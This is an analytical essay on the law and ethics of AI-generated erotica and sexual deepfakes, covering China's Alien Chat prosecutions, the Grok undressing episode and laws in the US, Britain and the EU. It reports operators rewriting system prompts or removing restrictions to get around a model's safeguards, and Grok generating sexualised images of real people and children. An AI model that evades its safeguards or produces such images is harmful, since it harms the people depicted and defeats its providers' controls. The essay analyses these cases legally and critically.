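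The reason for the exception supports arguments both for and against applying it here. The Court wanted to keep the state away from expression that is hardly distinct from thought, and a private request to a machine may reveal a person's fantasies as intimately as a diary does. Punishing him for the request would be rather like punishing him for the fantasy. But the ten pages are not a record of his own thinking, as a diary is, because he did not know what most of them would contain until he read them.

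Pictures are harder still because a model can give a person thousands of lifelike images in an evening. In 2001, what he could draw alone depended on his skill and patience, and most people's drawings would not have fooled an investigator. If the generated images leak, they can cause all the harms that police fear from such images, and some models were trained on photographs of real abuse. A court could reasonably decide that the exception protects his story and his sketches but not these images, since the judges created it partly because they thought private works posed little risk.

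The man's position would also be weaker if he used a company's online service. His request would go to the company's computers, which might store the result or pass it to a human reviewer. He could still argue that he meant to keep it private, like someone who stores a diary online. The company could not make that argument, because it would be producing the material for a customer.

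## China: criminal and regulatory limits on erotic chatbot fiction

Alien Chat, an app run in Shanghai, let customers talk to AI characters, and much of the talk was sexual. On 3 December 2026 an appeals court upheld prison sentences of four years and eighteen months for two people who ran it, as 刘 reported in *国内首起AI开发者涉黄获刑案二审宣判，罪名微调、刑期不变* (2026) for the Beijing News. Chinese regulations openly require AI companies to uphold official values, so this is a good case for asking whether a state may restrict fiction on moral grounds alone.

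### What the courts decided

Alien Chat launched in June 2023 and offered young people companionship and emotional support. It ran on a language model developed abroad, and its makers promoted it by ranking popular characters and rewarding their creators. By April 2024 it had about 116,000 registered users, of whom 24,000 paid, and had collected 3.63 million yuan (about $520,000) in membership fees. That month, after a user reported the app, police arrested its developer and operator.

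Police examined 12,495 chats from 150 paying users picked at random. They classed 3,618 of the chats (29%) as obscene, according to the Yangtse Evening Post (扬子晚报) report *“国内首例AI服务提供者涉黄案”二审宣判* (2026). The obscene chats involved 141 of the 150 users.

The authorities disagreed about what the crime was. Police detained one defendant on suspicion of producing obscene material for profit, prosecutors charged him with disseminating it, and in September 2025 the Xuhui District Court convicted both defendants of producing it. The appeals court convicted them of both producing and disseminating it, and left their sentences unchanged.

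Under Chinese law, a text can be obscene without having an audience. The Criminal Law covers books, films, pictures and other items that depict sexual acts in detail or blatantly promote pornography, with exceptions for scientific works and for art and literature of artistic value. A 2004 judicial interpretation extended this definition to electronic text, including short messages. The district court found that the app frequently generated such content, as Cao reports in *AI software under lens for facilitating porn talk* (2026). The court reached this finding even though one party to each chat was software and the other had asked for the text.

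Zhou Xiaoyang, a defence lawyer, pointed out that nobody had shared the chats publicly and that the users had steered them. "So, did this harm the users in any way?" he asked in the South China Morning Post's *Jailed Chinese AI chatbot developers appeal in landmark pornography case* (2026).

According to *China's First AI Pornography Case Is Adjourned at Second-Instance Trial* (Zhang, 2026), the district court accepted that the chats lacked the character of dissemination but held that they did serious social harm. It noted that the amount of obscene text, the number of members and the defendants' income were all far above the threshold for a crime. Those figures show that the business was large, but not that it injured anyone, because a large number of chats sets back someone's interests only if at least one of them does.

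The conviction would therefore stand however the four questions were answered. The charge did not depend on the characters resembling anyone real, and the customers had sought out the conversations. The court identified no later crime, and its reported reasoning did not depend on the customers' ages. Xu Hao, a Beijing lawyer whom Cao quotes, worries that unreviewed chats can damage users' health, especially that of minors. His concern is a good reason to check customers' ages but a weaker reason to close the service to adults.

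Hard paternalism could also explain the result, including why the law punishes the seller but not the customer. But a paternalist would want to know how the chats affected customers, and the court looked instead at the number of chats, the number of members and the amount of money involved.

### Who produced the text?

To convict the defendants of producing the text, the district court had to attribute it to them even though the customer had typed part of it and a foreign company's model had generated the rest. The defendants had repeatedly rewritten the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives with each conversation) to get around the model's restrictions. The court found that without those changes the model would not have kept producing obscene text. It also cited China's 2023 rules on generative AI, which hold the provider of a service responsible as the producer of the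 content the service generates.

Zhou replied that his client had only wanted livelier characters who met users' emotional needs, and that the foreign models of the time tended to produce sexual content anyway. He asked for experiments to test whether the same prompts would always produce it. The police sample counts against his argument to some extent, since 141 users out of 150 are more than a few determined customers. But many of the people who paid for the app may have chosen it for the sexual content.

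Yan Erpeng, a law professor at Hainan University, objected that developers supply a tool and at most help users produce pornography. Yan questioned punishing the developers if the users have committed no crime.

A court in Yuyao, Zhejiang province, gave a fuller answer in a similar case. Six people had removed the restrictions from an AI model and built a chatbot that generated erotic text and accompanying pictures. They argued that users chose the characters and typed the instructions. The court replied that users acted only within a framework that the developers had built and controlled. In *“训练”AI模型输出淫秽图片牟利，开发者获刑* (法治日报 [Legal Daily], 2026), Judge Zhu Zhanglin explained that producing obscene material means expressing ideas or feelings in it by conceiving, designing or arranging it. On this view, developers who design a chatbot to generate obscene material are producing it, even though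 users request the specific content.

That description seems reasonable for a service built for erotica. It fits much less well when one persistent user talks a general chatbot into writing a sex scene, because the developer designed the chatbot to refuse.

The Yuyao defendants received sentences ranging from three years and one month to three years and ten months. Zhu said sentences in such cases should depend partly on how widely the material spreads, and should distinguish public circulation from closed chats. In the Chinese cases, the content makes the act a crime, and the danger of its spreading affects the sentence. This reverses the liberal scheme Feinberg took from Hart, in which harm decides what counts as a crime and blame can affect the sentence.

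News reports of the Alien Chat appeal do not explain why the court added dissemination to the charge. One possible reason is that the character was part of a commercial service, so a business was sending erotic text to its subscribers, even though the chats may have felt private to each customer. Xu similarly says that the chats appear private but the platforms are public.

### What the regulations say

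The rules in *生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法* (2023) apply to generative AI services open to the public in China. Article 4 requires providers and users to respect social morality and uphold "core socialist values", an official list of twelve that includes prosperity, patriotism, freedom, honesty and friendship. None of the twelve is about sex, although a regulator could probably interpret "civility" to cover it. The article also forbids content including subversion, damage to the country's image, violence and obscenity. Earlier rules on synthetic media, 国家互联网信息办公室's *互联网信息服务深度合成管理规定* (2022), list promoting the same values as one of their purposes.

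Companion apps now have their own rules, which the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, published in draft on 27 December 2025. The draft barred obscenity, gambling, violence and defamation, among other things, according to Rahmat Lim's *China proposes new rules to govern human-like AI* (2026). It also required companies to warn users against excessive use and to intervene if users showed signs of addiction, according to a Reuters article that LexisNexis reposted as *China issues drafts rules to regulate AI with human-like interaction*.

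The regulator and four other government bodies issued the final version on 10 April 2026, and it took effect on 15 July. According to a Japanese translation, シティユーワ法律事務所's *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), the final version covers services that imitate a person's character, thinking and way of communicating in a continuing emotional interaction. Its first article lists national security, the public interest and people's legal rights as aims, and does not mention socialist values.

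Here is how the main provisions sort by the reason that best supports them.

| Provision | Source | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Uphold core socialist values and respect social morality | 2023 rules | Moral |
| No obscenity | 2023 rules, 2025 draft | Moral |
| No subversion or damage to the national image | 2023 rules | Protecting the state |
| No promotion of terrorism or ethnic hatred | 2023 rules | Harm to others |
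| No defamation | 2025 draft | Harm to others |
| Warnings about overuse, and intervention in cases of addiction | 2025 draft | Paternalist |
| No content that encourages minors to take risks or form harmful habits | Final 2026 rules | Paternalist, but for children |

The last entry comes from Xinhua's *China regulates AI human-like interaction services to protect minors* (2026). Mill could accept it because he exempted children from his principle. The provisions on addiction are mild if they only remind an adult how long he has been talking, but much stricter if they cut him off. 董 and 汪 (2026), in *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现*, criticise the final rules for using a single standard to decide who is vulnerable, and suggest also considering users' mental condition, which would bring the rules closer to soft paternalism.

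The final rules seem to be mostly about dependence. *AI 拟人化交互的监管主线与合规边界* (段, 王 and colleagues, 2026), an analysis from the law firm Han Kun, identifies the rules' central concern as the danger that human-like behaviour will lead users on. The rules still had a large effect on adults. *China switched off millions of AI boyfriends overnight* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent withdrew companion apps. One user, Li Linlin, cried for days after losing her AI boyfriend, according to *Chinese users of AI companions bereft after government tightens regulations* (ABC News, 2026).

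Fortune (2026) reports that ByteDance directed its users to another of its apps, which offers personalised AI characters and stories. Li said that app was not the same. If it remains available, the rules will have taken a relationship away from people while still allowing them fiction.

### A community's way of life

*价值嵌入与程序防御* (辛, 2026) compares the Chinese draft with laws in New York and California. According to the paper, American law treats AI as a neutral tool, lets adults decide what kind of relationship they want with it, and intervenes only to prevent extremes such as suicide. The paper describes the Chinese approach as treating users as vulnerable and as part of a network of social relationships that artificial intimacy can put at risk.

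The idea that intimacy belongs to a network of relations suggests a better argument for moralism than Devlin's fear that society will fall apart. Some good things exist only because many people keep them up together. A language is one, and customs about courtship and sex may be another. Such things can disappear through a series of choices that each seem harmless.

Towns already reason this way when they forbid a landowner to build a glass tower beside a medieval square. They have to show only that the square matters to residents, not that the tower would injure anyone. A community that thinks sexual intimacy belongs between human beings might likewise forbid businesses to sell an imitation of it.

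Hart's reply to Devlin, that a society can survive a change in its moral code, does not defeat this argument. People may have good reason to save their language even if they would all live comfortably after it died out.

Companies influence sexual customs, so customs don't develop by themselves even when the state stays neutral. Alien Chat, for example, ranked its characters by popularity and rewarded the people who created them. A moralist can reasonably prefer that a legislature influence these customs rather than an app's marketing department. She also doesn't need the weak evidence of harm that the British government relied on.

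However, someone has to decide what the community's way of life is. In American obscenity trials, jurors apply their community's standards, but in the Alien Chat case the Xuhui police appraised the chats. The regulator invited public comments on its draft, but it doesn't answer to voters in a competitive election. About 24,000 people paid for the app and at least one reported it, but we can infer very little from that about what the Chinese public thinks. Because Article 4 bans both obscenity and damage to the country's image, it is hard to separate the people's values from the government's interests. A democracy could avoid much of this difficulty, but its majority might still be wrong about what is worth protecting.

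The argument also has no clear limit. If a ban requires no proof of injury, a majority could forbid novels about divorce, atheism or gay couples on the same grounds. Devlin would weigh privacy and freedom against the immorality, and Chinese law makes an exception for art, but how much these considerations count depends on how much the majority cares about them.

Some users suspect that the July rules were really meant to raise the birth rate, though Angela Zhang, a law professor quoted in Fortune, points instead to psychological risks already seen in the United States. Still, the argument from a shared way of life could easily be used to justify rules meant to raise the birth rate. If marrying and having children is part of that way of life, even an AI boyfriend who never talks about sex may threaten it more than an obscene story does.

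The comparison with the medieval square also assumes that everyone shares the same customs. In a country with several religions and many nonreligious people, a national ban protects some people's customs at the expense of others'. A moralist could leave the decision to each locality, but an app is available everywhere. She could also say that people in a plural society share the habit of leaving one another alone, in which case protecting their way of life would mean allowing the chats.

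Planning rules protect the view from the street but do not tell people how to furnish their bedrooms, even in a town where everyone agrees. Alien Chat had a public side because it advertised and took money, so the argument gives some support to removing it from app stores, but much less to four years in prison. Zhou suggested that the authorities could have started with a warning or told the developers to correct the app.

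### Crude fiction and lifelike companions

The moral objection to obscenity does not depend on how realistic the material is. The China Newsweek (中国新闻周刊) article *确认了：系淫秽物品！陈某（00后）等7人获刑* (2026) describes another Zhejiang case, in which seven people used AI to make obscene pictures of characters from Chinese comics. They sold more than 130,000 pictures, in packs costing 5 to 20 yuan. The investigation began when a man who had paid 10 yuan for a pack of "custom character comics" disliked what he saw and went to the police. His complaint was about offense, which an accurate label would have prevented. But the court convicted the sellers over their whole trade, including sales to customers who knew what they were buying. It gave them suspended sentences of eight months to two years.

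A clumsy story with flat characters can be obscene on the same grounds as a conversation with a character who remembers personal details about the reader. Nobody would mistake a comic-book character for a real person, and most of the evidence against Alien Chat was plain text.

The July rules are different because they apply only when software imitates a person in a continuing emotional interaction. As the imitation improves, users may find it harder to leave, so the paternalist has more reason for concern. The moralist's complaint, by contrast, could also be made about a printed book. She may add that lifelike characters tempt more people or corrupt them more deeply, but she would need evidence for that prediction.

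## Grok's undressed images and the laws on sexual deepfakes

Most of the cases so far involved invented people, so no real person could complain of being depicted. A *sexual deepfake* is a synthetic sexual image, video or recording of an identifiable real person. It can damage that person's work, family relationships and reputation, so the harm principle can justify protecting her without any claim about what viewers may do later. Around New Year 2026, the chatbot Grok generated millions of sexualised images, many from photographs of real people.

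### What Grok did

Elon Musk, who owns the social network X, also founded xAI, the company that makes Grok. On 29 December 2025 X launched a feature that let users edit photographs by asking Grok. Users could upload pictures of strangers or celebrities, have Grok strip the people in them to their underwear or put them in bikinis and provocative poses, and post the results, according to a Guardian report excerpted in Briefly's *Grok AI generated about 3m sexualised images this month, research says* (2026). The intelligence company Peryton counted 199,612 requests on 2 January, the busiest day. The Daily Aus' *Grok created 3 million sexualised images in eleven days* reports that Musk joined in at first, reposting images of himself and Bill Gates in bikinis.

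Apps for undressing people in photographs had existed for years. But Grok worked inside a social network that already held the photographs. It posted its replies publicly, often directly under the woman's own post, so she and her followers were likely to see the picture.

The two main estimates of the scale come from the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaigning nonprofit, and the New York Times (2026). The CCDH classed 12,995 (65%) of a random sample of 20,000 images as sexualised, which implies about three million among the roughly 4.6 million images that Grok made in eleven days, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. The New York Times used one AI model to find images of women among 525,000 images from the first week of January and another to judge which images were sexual, then checked a selection by hand.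 It estimated that Grok made at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women in nine days. The two results are compatible, since the newspaper counted only images of women and covered a shorter period.

Neither figure is a count of victims. CCDH included pictures of people in swimwear, and it could not tell who had consented to the edits. Some users were presumably editing photographs of themselves.

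The most widely quoted number, 23,000 sexualised images of children, is extrapolated from 101 images in the sample. Chance alone could put the true figure anywhere from about 19,000 to 28,000, and mistakes about age add further uncertainty. Even 19,000 would be a large number for eleven days. Vergnolle (2026) writes in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* that Grok generated "at least" 23,000 images of child sexual abuse material. This overstates the finding, because 23,000 is a central estimate, not a minimum, and a picture that CCDH called sexualised may not meet the legal definition of abuse material.

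### Restrictions and investigations

X first blamed its users. At the start of January its safety account announced that anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it, according to Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026). On 9 January X limited Grok's image tools on the network to paying subscribers, and the British government complained that this merely made creating unlawful images a premium service. On 14 January X stopped all users, including subscribers, from using Grok to edit images of real people to show them in revealing clothes, although Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* reported that the separate Grok app would still do it. The next day, 29% of the sexualised images of children in CCDH's sample were still on X, according to South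 West Londoner's *Concerns rise over online harm*.

In October, The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) cited findings reported by Reuters that Grok still sexualised pictures of people on request, even when the user said the person had not consented.

Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok within a fortnight and later restored access. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, opened an investigation in January and could fine X up to 10% of its worldwide revenue. By mid-October, Ofcom was deciding whether X had broken its duties on illegal content. It had dropped the age-check part of the investigation after X changed its systems to keep pornography from children and unverified users, but it was still monitoring those systems.

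The European Commission is investigating X under the Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create. As of 3 December 2026, the Commission had announced no outcome. According to Vergnolle, none of X's three annual risk reports mentioned Grok, and one of them classed the spread of child abuse material as a "low risk item". Vergnolle argues that Grok is either part of X or a related system, so X had to assess it. This argument seems hard to rebut, because Grok was posting the pictures on X.

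### What a deepfake does to the person in it

The women objected because the pictures were of them and somebody else had decided how they should appear. Feinberg's offense principle does not explain what was wrong with most of these pictures. A bikini offends hardly anyone on a beach, and on his scale most of Grok's output would count as a minor nuisance to strangers scrolling past.

Humiliation by itself is not a harm in Feinberg's sense, but it rarely happens without other damage. In 2018 somebody put the face of the Indian journalist Rana Ayyub into a pornographic video, which spread from phone to phone. Her phone number then circulated with a screenshot, and strangers wrote to ask what she charged for sex. She went to hospital with palpitations. She later wrote that she had become much more careful about what she posted and often censored herself. The abuse damaged her safety, health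 and work and violated her right not to be treated this way, so it was a harm in Feinberg's sense.

Sexual extortion used to require a real intimate picture, usually one the victim had sent to someone. In 2023 the FBI warned that criminals were making fakes from ordinary social media photos and threatening to release them unless the victim sent money or real sexual images. The victim knows the picture is fake but complies because she expects other people to believe it, or to enjoy it whether or not they believe it.

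YAC News' *GOP Trump loyalists stall House bill on AI-generated rape media* (2026) reports that survivors described lost work, fear and months spent trying to get images removed. The outlet is an activist one and this is testimony, but it is easy to see how the images could lead to lost work. An employer who finds the picture may think it is real, or may know it is fake and still prefer to hire someone whose name doesn't bring it up in a search.

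Women in public life have particular reason to worry about sexual deepfakes. Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted and Ignored*, searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament. They found 50 members "depicted in or associated with" deepfake pornography, including 46 women, or about one in six of the Parliament's women. The phrase "associated with" is broad. Only eight of the 50, all women, appeared in manipulated images that were live at the time. The 50 also include 22 members whose portraits or biographies appeared on pages linking to an undressing tool. Other results were old search records, which might mean only that a site had used a politician's name to attract visitors.

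The researchers could find live fakes of about 3% of the women, not one in six. Both figures are worrying, for different reasons. A page that puts an undressing tool beside a politician's official portrait encourages every visitor to make a new fake of her, and a woman deciding whether to stand for election may reasonably consider that.

Some of these harms can occur even when nobody is fooled. The employer believes the picture is real, but harassers may not care whether it is, and a woman can withdraw from public life because of pictures that everyone knows are fake. This creates a problem for the laws discussed later.

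The argument from equal standing, which Canadian courts heard in pornography cases, is also stronger here than it was for a picture on a private laptop. Anyone reading the replies to a woman's post could see that strangers were free to undress her in images and faced no consequences.

### How common is it?

The broadest survey, published in 2024 by Rebecca Umbach and colleagues, covered more than 16,000 people in ten countries. Of these, 2.2% said they had been victims of deepfake pornography, and 1.8% admitted to making, sharing or otherwise taking part in it. Thorn, an American child-safety organisation, surveyed 1,200 people aged 13 to 20 in late 2024. About one in 17 said somebody had made a deepfake nude of them, and one in eight knew someone it had happened to.

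In an earlier survey of 6,109 people in Britain, Australia and New Zealand, Asher Flynn and colleagues found that about 14% reported that someone had made, shared or threatened to share a digitally altered sexual image of them. This rate is far higher than the ten-country survey's, probably because the earlier survey covered threats and every kind of altered image, including crude ones, while the ten-country survey asked specifically about deepfake pornography. Better technology can't explain the higher rate, since the earlier survey predates modern image generators.

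A woman cannot report a picture she has never heard of, so sexual deepfakes have probably been made of more people than these surveys show. But a respondent may also count a clumsy joke that did her no lasting damage. The surveys count victims better than they measure what happened to them afterwards, and the evidence for lost work or abandoned careers still comes mostly from individuals who have spoken about it.

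### Four laws and what they forbid

The *Take It Down Act*, which President Trump signed in May 2025, makes it a US federal crime to knowingly publish certain intimate images of an identifiable person online, whether the images are real or "digital forgeries". For a forgery of an adult, prosecutors must show that the person did not consent to publication and that the publisher intended or caused harm, which can be psychological, financial or reputational. The image must not concern a matter of public interest or show something the person had voluntarily exposed in public. Threatening to publish such a forgery in order to extort or intimidate is also a crime.

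The statute covers a forgery only if a reasonable person, viewing it as a whole, could not tell it from an authentic picture of the person depicted. Since 19 May 2026, platforms have also had to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request from that person and make reasonable efforts to find identical copies.

Mill could accept most of this statute. It protects real people, applies only when there is harm or an intention to harm, and doesn't cover anyone who keeps the picture private.

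Britain goes further. Sharing an intimate deepfake without consent has been a crime in England and Wales since 2024. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 also makes it a crime to intentionally create such an image of an adult, or ask someone else to create one, without the adult's consent and without reasonably believing that the adult consents. Ministers hurried this newer offence into force in February 2026 because of Grok. The image must appear to be a photograph or film of the person in an intimate state. The prosecutor need not show that the maker meant harm or showed the image to anyone, though the maker can plead a reasonable excuse. This offence adds to the British ban on tools for making such images.

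The newest of the four laws, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), amended the AI Act to prohibit AI systems that generate realistic intimate images of an identifiable person without explicit consent. The ban has applied since 2 December, and Jarovsky's *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (2026) sets out its wording. A company breaks the rule if its system is meant to generate such images. It also breaks the rule if it has not taken reasonable precautions and the images are a foreseeable result that users can reproduce without significant technical changes. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, with a lower cap for small firms.

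The part about foreseeable results seems to fit Grok in January. X could say that customers had misused a general chatbot, and that might have been enough under a law aimed only at purpose-built undressing apps. Under the new rule, the company would have to show that it had tried to stop the misuse.

The ban on *using* such tools applies only to "deployers", and the AI Act's definition of a deployer leaves out people who use a system for personal, non-professional purposes. A man who undresses a colleague's photograph at home is probably not a deployer, though national criminal law may still apply to him. A separate European directive requires member states to criminalize sharing such fakes publicly where this is likely to cause serious harm, but they have until June 2027 to comply.

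The *DEFIANCE Act*, an American bill that is not yet law, would let the person depicted in a sexual deepfake sue for damages instead of waiting for a prosecutor. According to Semblen's *The DEFIANCE Act (S. 1837)* (2026), she could sue anyone who knowingly made the deepfake, shared it, requested and received it, or held it intending to share it, if that person knew she had not consented or recklessly ignored whether she had. Damages would be $150,000, or $250,000 if the deepfake was connected with assault, stalking or harassment. She could sue under a pseudonym, which matters because an ordinary lawsuit would draw attention to the picture she wants people to forget.

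The Senate passed the bill on 13 January, while the Grok story was in the news, but the House has not voted on it. CBS News' *Paris Hilton returns to Capitol to push for House vote* (2026) reports that Hilton, who says more than 100,000 sexual deepfakes of her exist, went back to the Capitol in November to ask for a vote. If the House does not pass the bill before this Congress ends, supporters will have to reintroduce it in the next one.

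Suppose a man makes a sexual picture of a colleague. The table shows what each measure would do about three versions of it.

| | Realistic, but labelled as fake | An obvious drawing | Realistic, but never shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take It Down Act (in force) | Probably covered, though a prominent label leaves room for argument | Not covered | Not covered, unless he threatens to publish it |
| British creation offence (in force) | Covered if it still looks like a photograph | Not covered | Covered |
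| EU ban under the AI Act (in force) | Covered, as a ban on the tool | Not covered | The tool's provider may be liable, but probably not a private user |
| DEFIANCE Act (stalled in the House) | Covered | Not covered | Covered, since making it is enough |

For adults, all four laws would stop applying at the first of the four questions, because each requires an identifiable person. The American obscenity statute and the Chinese rules, by contrast, apply to invented people too. The EU regulation also prohibits tools that generate child sexual abuse material, including wholly synthetic images. The EU says this is partly because such images risk "normalising" sexual violence against children, which is a claim about downstream harm and needs the same evidence as earlier claims of that kind.

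None of the four depends on whether an unwilling person saw the picture. The British offence would apply even if only the man who made the picture ever saw it. Grok, which posted its pictures in public, raises no question as hard as whether the colleague is harmed by a picture she never learns about.

### The bikini problem

The Grok images that most people heard about showed people in bikinis, which the new laws mostly do not cover. The Take It Down Act covers images of exposed intimate parts or sexually explicit conduct. The EU regulation expressly excludes realistic images of partly undressed people if their intimate parts are not visible and no sexually explicit activity is shown. British law covers more, because it can treat a person wearing only underwear as being in an intimate state, though it is less certain whether this extends to bikinis.

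A lawmaker might defend the line as reserving criminal law for the worst cases. Few people want police to investigate a teenager who edits a friend into a silly swimsuit, and a rule against all unflattering edits would also cover much political satire. But the line depends on how much skin the picture shows, which is an odd test if the wrong is done to a particular woman. A bikini picture that two hundred strangers post under her announcement of a new job may harm her more than an explicit one that one stranger posts on an obscure website. British harassment law might cover the two hundred strangers, if anyone could identify them and prove that they acted together.

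Enforcement is a more immediate difficulty. On 3 December, a day after the European ban took effect, NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) reported that nine of the ten most popular undressing sites were still available in the EU. One day is too short to judge a new law, but Shultz and colleagues had already complained that Europe's strictest duties fall on the largest platforms, while most of the material sits on small sites, often outside Europe. They want search engines to drop seized websites automatically, and payment companies and app stores to share responsibility. They also want regulators to act on their own initiative, because existing European rules require the victim to find and report each picture herself.

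Vergnolle wonders whether Europe needed another law when the Commission hadn't finished enforcing the Digital Services Act. The complaint seems fair in the case of X, but it is less convincing for an undressing site with few visitors, because the Act's duties on very large platforms don't apply to it.

### Why defamation and privacy law fit badly

New laws were needed even though courts have long protected reputation and privacy. Suppose a man posts a realistic fake nude of the schoolteacher next door, with a caption stating that it is AI-generated. Jacob Noti-Victor, reviewing an article by the legal scholar Benjamin Sobel for the online journal Jotwell, goes through the American claims she might bring, and none quite fits her case.

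Defamation requires a false statement that purports to be fact. The caption makes clear that the picture is not a record of anything, so the neighbour can argue that he made no false statement about her. One privacy claim covers the disclosure of private facts, but he has disclosed none, since he doesn't know what she looks like undressed and the body in the picture isn't hers. Another, "false light", covers offensive falsehoods, so the caption defeats it for the same reason it defeats defamation. The right of publicity generally lets people control only commercial uses of their likeness. The nearest claim is appropriation, which protects a person's dignity as well as her earnings. But it usually requires the defendant to have gained some advantage from using her likeness, and the neighbour has gained only amusement.

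Most of the new statutes avoid this problem by making the caption irrelevant. Noti-Victor reports that the laws Sobel surveyed generally apply to realistic pictures of identifiable people, whether or not the distributor intends to deceive or harm, and do not accept a disclaimer as an excuse. They therefore cannot be laws against lying, and Sobel sees them as laws against an especially offensive way of taking someone's likeness.

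A practical argument supports the same result, because a caption is easy to crop out. Even if the neighbour's picture deceives nobody on the page where he posts it, somebody may copy it without the caption, and a day later it may deceive the teacher's whole school. A rule that excused labelled fakes would let the person who made and posted the picture escape liability for that deception. This argument depends on deception, however, so it would not cover a fake whose label nobody could remove.

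Ross (2026), in *Pornographic Deepfakes and Ugly Social Facts*, thinks lawyers have given up on defamation too soon. A typical deepfake, which comes with no caption, falsely conveys to other people that an identifiable woman posed nude or took part in pornography, and it plainly damages her reputation. That satisfies the basic elements of a defamation claim.

Ross sees a different difficulty, which is that some courts ask whether a statement *should* lower a person in the eyes of her community, not only whether it would. In 2012, a New York appeals court held that falsely calling someone gay is no longer automatically defamatory, because treating it as such would endorse a prejudice. A judge might similarly reason that posing nude is not shameful, so a false claim that a woman did so is not defamatory. Even if that view of nudity is enlightened, the teacher would still be out of a job. Ross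 calls such prejudices "ugly social facts" in the article's title and uses deepfakes to show the harm of ignoring them.

Ross seems right about this. A court can recognise that people will treat a woman worse without agreeing that they ought to. Ross's view also fits Feinberg's definition of harm, since her interests have suffered whether or not her employer is being reasonable.

Still, the argument helps only when viewers might believe the picture is real. Everyone in the thread had watched the user ask Grok for the picture that appeared under the woman's own post, so she could not easily show that anyone took it for a photograph. Because Grok worked in public, the humiliation was worse and a defamation claim was weaker.

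### Looking authentic and being recognisable

Rothman (2026), in *Reframing Deepfakes*, contrasts two kinds of statute. Pennsylvania's law on forged digital likenesses covers a forgery only if it is "likely to deceive a reasonable person" into believing it is genuine. California's law on sexual deepfakes requires a realistic picture of an identifiable person but does not require anyone to believe that the events took place. Rothman thinks regulation should depend on whether the person depicted authorised the fake and whether it deceives the public.

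Whether a fake deceives its viewers is a separate question from whether the person shown consented to it. An adult performer might license a digital double of herself to a website, which then passes the videos off as real recordings. The customers have been deceived, but she has no complaint. The captioned picture of the teacher deceives nobody, yet she has every reason to complain. A rule against deception would cover the website but not the neighbour. A rule against using a person without her consent would reverse those results, and it is much closer to what victims say is wrong.

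The Take It Down Act falls between the two kinds. It requires an identifiable person who has not consented, which suggests that the wrong is using her. But it also requires that the forgery be indistinguishable from an authentic picture, which suggests that the wrong is fooling people. A defendant could argue that a picture with "FAKE" printed across it, viewed as a whole, can be distinguished from a real one. The DEFIANCE Act rules out this argument by providing that a label makes no difference.

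The EU regulation is the clearest on the role of realism. Its test is whether the person's face, voice or body appears in a credible, lifelike way. The setting may be absurd, and the body need not match the person's own. A realistic picture of the teacher undressed on the moon would count, even though nobody could believe she had been there. Cartoonish and physically impossible bodies do not count.

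But if the wrong lies in using the person, it is not obvious why a drawing should be exempt. A skilful cartoon of the teacher, with her name underneath, also uses her sexually, and her pupils would pass it round just as eagerly. One reason for the exemption is that a realistic image affects people even when they know it is false. They feel that they have seen her, and may find it hard to forget the picture when they next meet her. This is plausible, but psychologists would need to test it, and a vicious enough drawing might have the same effect.

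The other reason is free speech. Caricaturists have always mocked real people rudely. *Hustler Magazine v. Falwell* (1988) concerned a magazine's parody advertisement in which the preacher Jerry Falwell seemed to describe losing his virginity to his mother in an outhouse. The jury found that nobody could reasonably take it as fact, but awarded him damages for emotional distress. The Supreme Court unanimously overturned the award. It held that a public figure cannot win damages for such a parody unless it contains a false statement of fact, made knowingly or recklessly, and that "outrageousness" is too subjective a standard for political debate.

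That decision protects cartoonists, but it also threatens laws against labelled deepfakes, at least those of politicians. Noti-Victor notes that American courts have generally refused to let the state punish written sexual fantasies about real people, however disturbing, and asks how a picture that misleads nobody is different. Mei (2026), in *The Disintegration of Free Speech*, argues that existing doctrine largely protects AI-generated sexual images despite the harm they do, because they don't fit comfortably into any established exception. Obscenity law would cover some of the most explicit images, but only because of what they show, so it would treat a picture of the teacher the same as a picture of an invented person.

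The Supreme Court has not ruled on the question. The Take It Down Act is probably the easiest of these measures to defend, since it requires harm or intended harm and makes an exception for matters of public concern. The teacher's case also ought to be treated differently from Falwell's, because she is not a public figure and a fake nude of her contributes nothing to any debate. A court could protect her without restricting parody, but it would then have to decide how much of that protection a member of Congress should get.

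## Likenesses used without the person's knowledge: private deepfakes and videos of the dead

Britain's ban on creating intimate deepfakes would cover a man who makes a sexual video of a colleague, watches it alone and then deletes it. She never hears of it, nobody thinks less of her, and her life goes on much as it would have otherwise. A supporter of the ban needs to explain what he has done to her. Videos of dead people raise a similar difficulty, since the dead cannot find out about them.

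### The pervert's dilemma

The philosopher Carl Öhman named this difficulty the "pervert's dilemma" in 2020. *Deepfakes at Face Value* (Kirkpatrick 2026) retells his example, in which one person posts pictures and videos of herself online and another uses them to make a pornographic deepfake of her. The technology guarantees that she can never find out and that nobody but the maker can ever see it. Öhman expects most people to say that the maker has still done something wrong. Yet hardly anyone objects to ordinary sexual fantasies, which are also private and based on what the other person has chosen to show. So it seems we must either accept the deepfake or condemn the fantasy.

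Some obvious differences between a private deepfake and a fantasy don't explain why they would differ morally. Only the video can leak, but the example rules out leaks. Making a video may once have taken enough effort to suggest worse intentions, but it now takes a few clicks, and nobody thinks a fantasy becomes wrong if a person works hard at it.

Öhman argues that sexual deepfakes and sexual fantasies differ as social practices. Both sexes fantasise, but men make most sexual deepfakes and most of them depict women. He thinks the practice helps to reduce women as a group to sexual objects. Considered entirely on its own, he says, a private deepfake is no worse than a fantasy. But people can't help seeing it as part of the wider practice, and perhaps they shouldn't try to see it in isolation.

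That answer gives society a reason to object, but it gives the woman in the video little reason of her own. A single deepfake makes no noticeable difference to the position of women, and Öhman himself compares it to a grain in a heap of sand. Kirkpatrick, a philosopher at Oxford, adds that such a video of a rich and powerful man would also seem to wrong him. Sexism may explain why the practice is worse for women, but it can't explain why the video wrongs him.

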